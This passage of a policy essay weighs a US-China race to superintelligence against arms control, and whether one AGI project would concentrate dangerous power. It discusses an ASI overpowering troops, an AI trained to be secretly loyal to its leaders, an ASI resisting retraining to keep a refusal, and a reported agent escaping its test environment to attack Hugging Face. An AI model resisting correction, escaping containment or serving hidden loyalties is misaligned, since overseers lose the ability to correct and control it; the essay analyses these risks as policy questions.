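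Even if imperfect checks can be enough, arms control agreements are uncommon. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Katzke and Futerman rely on. Inspectors have to see enough to know that a country is complying, but what they see may also help its enemies. A country checking that its rival hasn't built one kind of weapon might learn which other kinds it has. If the inspections needed for others to trust an agreement would reveal too much, a country may prefer to pay for an arms race.

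In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe apply this to technologies with both military and civilian uses. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to look more closely. If the technology is also used throughout the economy and the armed forces, close inspection reveals more secrets. Agreements are most likely to work when the banned activity is easy to recognise and separate from other activities.

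Katzke and Futerman accept that AI in general fails both tests, but think ASI development passes. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and specialised chips that inspectors could identify. ASI also wouldn't be part of the economy until somebody had finished building it. A country could protect its military secrets by keeping its ASI training computers separate from those that run its military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices built into chips could add further checks.

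This describes a Manhattan Project better than it describes AI development in 2026, when commercial companies do the frontier work in commercial data centres. A satellite can show that a data centre exists and roughly how big it is, but not whether the computers inside are training a better office assistant or taking a step towards ASI. The company may not know either, since the same model could turn out to be both. The research that could lead to ASI is already part of the economy, even though finished ASI isn't, and inspectors would see valuable trade secrets. So the two governments could probably check that neither was building a dedicated ASI facility, but they would find it much harder to check that none of their companies was on the way to ASI.

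One way around this would be to ban training runs above a certain size, whatever their purpose, because inspectors can measure computing power more easily than intentions. Such a limit would stop some useful products, making mutual restraint less attractive. If that lowered restraint's score from 10 to 6 and nothing else changed, the threshold would rise from 11% to 20%, which is still fairly low. The bigger problem is that the limit would have to keep falling as methods improved. Katzke and Futerman concede that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would make ASI development harder to control.

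Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a moratorium. Katzke and Futerman think that leaders who understood how easily an ASI project could lead to war would need little further enforcement. This is plausible for a government project, but a company's directors may not expect their next product to lead to war.

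### Why a government might race anyway

Some leaders may want to win. Katzke and Futerman exclude this by assuming that states mainly want to survive, but Amodei's "entente" openly aims at military superiority. Even a defensive government could value sole victory more than mutual restraint, because agreements can collapse, while a country with ASI under its control might never have to fear a rival again. If the risks of war and loss of control were small, that lasting security could easily be worth more than 10. Katzke and Futerman would answer that the risks aren't small, so even here much depends on how likely a country is to keep control of its ASI.

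Some people also expect researchers to solve the control problem in time. Tegmark challenged them to publish a plan. He doesn't believe companies that say they have one but can't reveal it to competitors, because a company that lost the race would still be much better off if the winner could control its AGI. This good argument also applies to countries, since the United States has good reason to want Chinese AI to be controllable. Researchers have published outlines of plans, but none has the kind of numerical guarantee Tegmark wants. A government that thought its rival was about to win would probably accept much less. It would still need some reason for confidence, and in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

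Others fear a lasting dictatorship more than loss of control. They would consider letting China win alone far worse than a race, so they should score holding back alone well below 0. If that score is −8 and the others stay the same, the threshold rises from 11% to 53%. A government that gained very little from racing alone could then race only because it feared being left behind.

A Chinese victory could lead to a Chinese dictatorship only if the Chinese government could control the ASI. If nobody can control it, that government would lose power along with everyone else, and Tegmark expects the result to be an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother. The fear of dictatorship therefore supports racing only to the extent that control is likely. Someone who thought control was, say, 50% likely could reasonably worry about both dictatorship and loss of control.

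People also disagree morally about which outcome is worse. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of mankind. Katzke and Futerman quote him but don't rely on his view, because they want an argument that works for governments that put their own survival first.

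### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue when Trump visited China in May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. They also promised a further exchange in November, according to the official list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that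 it wasn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China AI dialogue had started, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

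The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

None of these agreements limits what either country may build. A government could keep a person involved in every military decision and still race to ASI. The incident channel could help keep a misunderstanding from becoming a war, which matters if rivals might attack each other's data centres, but it gives neither side a way to check the other's AI development. Xi's remark about human control is close to Tegmark's position, but it is only a public statement. Trump's dislike of regulation is a problem for Tegmark even without a treaty, because Tegmark's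 plan begins with national safety standards.

The United States and China left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). American controls may slow Chinese AI development, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to doubt that the United States would hold back if it were ahead.

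## Whether one project would concentrate too much power

A country could race to ASI without starting a war, keep the system under control, and still lose its democracy. In a single secret project, a very small group would give the system its orders.

### The same advantage at home

If ASI gave the United States a decisive advantage over China, whoever directed the ASI would have the same advantage over other Americans. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a successful coup far more likely, whether the ASI was controlled by a company, the project's leader or part of the national security establishment. A coup normally fails if enough soldiers refuse orders or enough officials refuse to work. An ASI that could replace these people would remove that protection.

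The limits on government also depend on institutions being able to resist one another. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, asks how Congress could oversee an agency that controlled ASI, or how courts could enforce a ruling against it. Secrecy would make this worse, because a race project would have to work fast and out of public view. The public would have no say in what it built and might find out only when it was too late.

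Democracy is also the usual reason for wanting the United States to win. Aschenbrenner hoped that Americans could rely on the wisdom of the people who wrote their constitution. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but only if the United States stays liberal.

The argument draws on *The Enlightened Absolutists*, a 2024 essay by Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh about ASI and the republican tradition, which protects the public by limiting what any ruler can do. The essay traces this idea to Polybius, who thought the Roman Republic was stable because its consuls, senate and assemblies could each check the others. ASI would be so powerful that no such limit on its controllers seems credible. The best remaining hope might be an enlightened despot, which the American founders wanted to avoid.

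*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers a case in which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, builds the first ASI and the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends troops to capture the data centres, the ASI defeats them. If Congress orders DARPA to hand over the system, DARPA can refuse. The essay describes two ways democracy might survive. Progress might be slow enough, and AI widely enough distributed, that no new system could overpower all the copies of the previous one. Or the ASI might refuse any order that would end democracy.

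Katzke and Futerman also want an ASI that would refuse such orders, as a good soldier would. But it would also have to resist retraining, or its controllers could remove the refusal. Engineers might then be unable to fix a mistake in the ASI, so protecting democracy in this way makes loss of control more likely.

One reader of the essay replied that a messy, contested outcome is more likely than a dictatorship. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't establish stable governments there. People inside the project might leak its plans or sabotage a coup, and its data centres would depend on outside electricity and workers. These are good points about an early system, but they get weaker as machines take over more of the work. The reader also noted that nuclear weapons hadn't led to totalitarianism. That comparison is less convincing,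 because a ruler can't use an atomic bomb to read everyone's messages or replace the police, and an ASI might be able to do both.

### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined whether one project would be better or worse than several by comparing the effects on racing, security against theft, and the concentration of power.

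A single project would end the race between Western companies, which should leave more time for safety. But Hadshar and Davidson think the gain may be small. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could slow a race between several projects. Competition can also improve safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling all Western computing power could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause later. But China might pool its own resources in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the American project by blockading Taiwan. A central project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive. A government that had justified the project as a race would find it politically harder to pause, which is a problem for Aschenbrenner's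 plan to spend part of the lead on safety.

One project would have fewer systems to secure and better access to government protection. It would also be a more attractive target, and enemies might attack it earlier. The government could instead protect several companies or require them to protect themselves. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing is more likely to keep AI models from terrorists and minor states than from China, which is the most skilled at stealing them and would have even more reason to try if there were only one project.

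They are more confident about power, and give three ways in which a single project would concentrate it:

- *It would have no Western rivals.* Fewer outsiders would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing.
- *It would have less reason to sell its best systems.* Competing companies have to offer customers good products, but a monopoly can keep the most advanced AI for itself.
- *It would be closer to the government.* There is only one president, who can be closely involved with one project more easily than with five.

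Centralizing AGI development in one project would make a coup easier. The project's leaders could train an AI to be secretly loyal to them, and with no competing experts, outsiders would be less likely to notice. Rules could help, such as letting other companies adapt and sell the project's models or banning the project from political lobbying. But without the competition that makes companies share their technology, the project would share its own only as long as the policy lasted.

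Hadshar and Davidson's "best guess" is that centralizing is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power. They call the work a rough research note and say it is very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad. They think how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. They also reject the idea that centralization is inevitable. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, for example, the market has room for a second developer. The government could also limit the leader's advantage by requiring it to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

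Whether one project is safer than several depends on how likely AI is to escape control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at under 10%, which they note is lower than many estimates. Someone who thinks the risk is higher will worry that every extra project is another chance to build a dangerous system. Suppose, for illustration, that a permanent seizure of power is 15% likely with one project and 3% likely with five, and that each project has the same independent chance of losing control.

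| Chance that each project loses control | Risk of either disaster, one project | Risk of either disaster, five projects |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 12% |
| 5% | 19% | 25% |

Five projects are safer as long as each one's chance of losing control is below about 3%. In reality the chances wouldn't be independent, because companies use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes. Five projects would therefore add less risk than the table suggests, though racing could make each of them more careless.

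Hadshar and Davidson compare having one AGI project with having several, rather than with having none. Their conclusion therefore supports leaving AGI to competing companies at least as much as it supports Tegmark's position.

### The case for spreading AI widely

Some opponents of centralization want as many people as possible to have powerful AI. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made this case in August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that people's values conflict, so no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, however carefully it was designed. He thinks safety should come from a balance of power instead. For example, someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but he argues that the courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. In his view, the most dangerous thing a lab could do is train powerful models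 and keep them for itself, which is what a secret state project would do.

He promises less openness than this suggests, because the essay commits Meta to releasing only "some open source models". Meta said it was releasing the weights of Muse Glimmer and would later release those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). People can download and alter Muse Glimmer but don't get everything that went into making it, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. Most people would use Meta's own service, which would be free up to a limit, with extra computing power sold at auction. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for releases. Even if Meta couldn't read people's conversations, running agents for billions of people would give it a lot of power.

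Mike Masnick, who has no AI model to sell, makes a similar objection in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026). He agrees with Zuckerberg about open models and the danger of concentrated power. But he blames Zuckerberg more than anyone for replacing an open web with closed social networks, and notes that Zuckerberg recognized the danger just as Meta was losing the AI race. These are good reasons to doubt Meta's promises, but not the argument, which Masnick had been making for years.

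In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, June 2026), Adam Thierer argues against state control on more general grounds. He opposes both "hard" nationalization, in which the government owns the companies, and "soft" forms such as taking shares in them. He says people find out which ideas work through competition, whereas officials would have to guess in advance which firms and technical approaches deserved support. He would deal with AI's risks through general regulation and broad taxes. His argument is strong for ordinary products, but it is less helpful if one company might win so completely that competition ends.

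People often cite the race with China as a reason for centralizing. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) uses the same race to argue against it, because the United States can beat China at building the best AI but not at centralization, which comes naturally to an authoritarian state. However, it accepts a limit that Zuckerberg resists, saying that nobody can responsibly give strangers AI that would materially help them make a pathogen.

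### Whether a balance would hold

Zuckerberg's example of lawyers works because two lawyers in a courtroom oppose each other directly. With biological weapons, however, one person's ability to make a virus doesn't cancel another's, and defenders need time to produce and distribute a vaccine. Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous materials rather than knowledge, approving treatments faster, and changing course if harmful cases appear. In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the journalist Casey Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, objects that this approach doesn't address harms that people can't learn from in time, such as an engineered pandemic.

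Cybersecurity supports Zuckerberg's argument better, since the same AI can find weaknesses for attackers or defenders. He notes that the AI company Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to patch weaknesses after a security incident in the summer of 2026, and he expects superintelligence eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, cheap open models could help attackers, who need only one important weakness that defenders have missed. However, keeping models closed wouldn't stop an attacker who bought or stole access to one.

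A balance also needs systems of roughly equal strength. Zuckerberg writes that AI companies copy each other's innovations within months, but also that a lead of even two months is "incredibly valuable". If AI researchers made a decade of progress in a year, as Aschenbrenner expects, a two-month lead would equal about 20 months of progress at the old pace. The public may also get the strongest models late. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of a model called Astra because of its possible hacking abilities, according to Platformer. People who download a model also need computers to run it, so somebody with a few chips can't match a company with data centres, even if both have the same weights.

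Zuckerberg himself describes how the balance could fail. An AI that improved its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. At that ratio, a system with just over 1% of the world's computing power would produce more intelligence than the other 99%. He answers that several labs might reach this point at about the same time, and that those committed to serving individuals should build enough computing power to keep up while using most of it for people's own goals. This would require many companies to cooperate in an industry he calls probably the most competitive in history.

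He doesn't want equality between citizens and the state, either. The government would get early versions of new models during training so that it could repair critical systems, and perhaps keep an advantage for some time. This is sensible for defence, but it gives a head start to the institution he fears could become tyrannical. In *AGI, governments, and free societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe two dangers. AGI could make the state despotic, or it could strengthen private groups until the state could no longer govern. Preventing a state monopoly addresses only the first danger.

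### Public ownership as another answer

Without a state project, a few companies would probably still hold most of the power. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argued that a handful of billionaires should not decide AI's future. He proposed a one-time 50% tax that the largest AI companies would pay in shares, giving the public half the votes and half the wealth.

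A seven-person commission would manage the shares, according to his office's announcement, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. At current valuations the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and a 5% dividend would pay every American just over $1,000 a year. Fortune (2026) considered the bill unlikely to become law and noted that many of the most valuable AI companies make no profit.

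Others want to go further. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for more than a half share. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 2026), Spencer Ackerman compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that nobody should leave to oligarchs. He also criticises Anthropic's regulatory proposals, which he says would let regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage.

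Unlike a Manhattan Project, Sanders's plan would leave the companies separate, and it is meant to let the public slow AI down. But seven commissioners would vote half the shares in every leading AI company, so the companies would be much less independent of one another and of the government. Hadshar and Davidson value having several projects because of that independence. The plan would give the public more control over the companies' owners, but it would also make it easier for a president with a loyal commission to control all the companies.

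### Safeguards for a central project

A supporter of a central project could accept much of this and try to reduce the risk through the project's design. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) takes no position on whether to centralize AGI development, but recommends seven safeguards in case that happens. The most important for this argument is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving an AI more permissions. Staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. A protected channel would let staff raise objections anonymously, through a representative, and get a decision on them. Separate teams would audit the project, estimate its risks, and prepare for crises, including an attempt by insiders to seize power.

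These measures would help most before the project had ASI. Until then, its leaders would need money, chips and staff, and the board could threaten to withhold them. Afterwards, the board, like Congress and the courts, couldn't force the people who controlled the ASI to obey. It would therefore have to stop the project early, on uncertain evidence, while the government was worried about China.

To limit a central project's power, Hadshar and Davidson suggest that it do only the first, most expensive stage of training and the safety testing, then share models close to its best with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Outsiders would then have strong AI of their own as well as a legal right to complain. This would be an improvement, but if the project's leaders wanted to escape these limits, they could start by withholding their next model.

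### Many builders or none

Critics who want to spread AI widely disagree with Tegmark about what should replace the project. He wants nobody to build AGI until its developers can show that they can control it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthony Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by calling for governments to bring about a pause on advanced AI and encourage controllable tools instead. Zuckerberg thinks that delaying American models by even a month could add significant risk.

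Tegmark thinks dividing AGI among many owners doesn't help if none of them can control it. Newton makes the same point in criticizing Zuckerberg, who treats safety mostly as a question of who has AI. An OpenAI agent that was supposed to stay in an isolated test environment had attacked Hugging Face that summer, and giving more people such an agent would not have made it easier to contain.

Zuckerberg replies that once billions of people trust personal agents with their affairs, developers will have solved the problem of making AI follow its users' wishes. But people trust products for many reasons, and an agent that books flights reliably could behave differently if it had far more power. For AI that improves itself, he suggests only that labs watch its goals carefully, and coordinate and adjust if they see signs of harmful behaviour.

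The decentralizers fairly object that somebody would have to enforce a pause. A government that could inspect every large data centre and stop any training run would have a lot of power, and Zuckerberg warns that restricting AI leads to centralization. Even Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, rate its danger of lock-in as medium. But an inspector who can stop a training run has much less power than someone who can give orders to an ASI.
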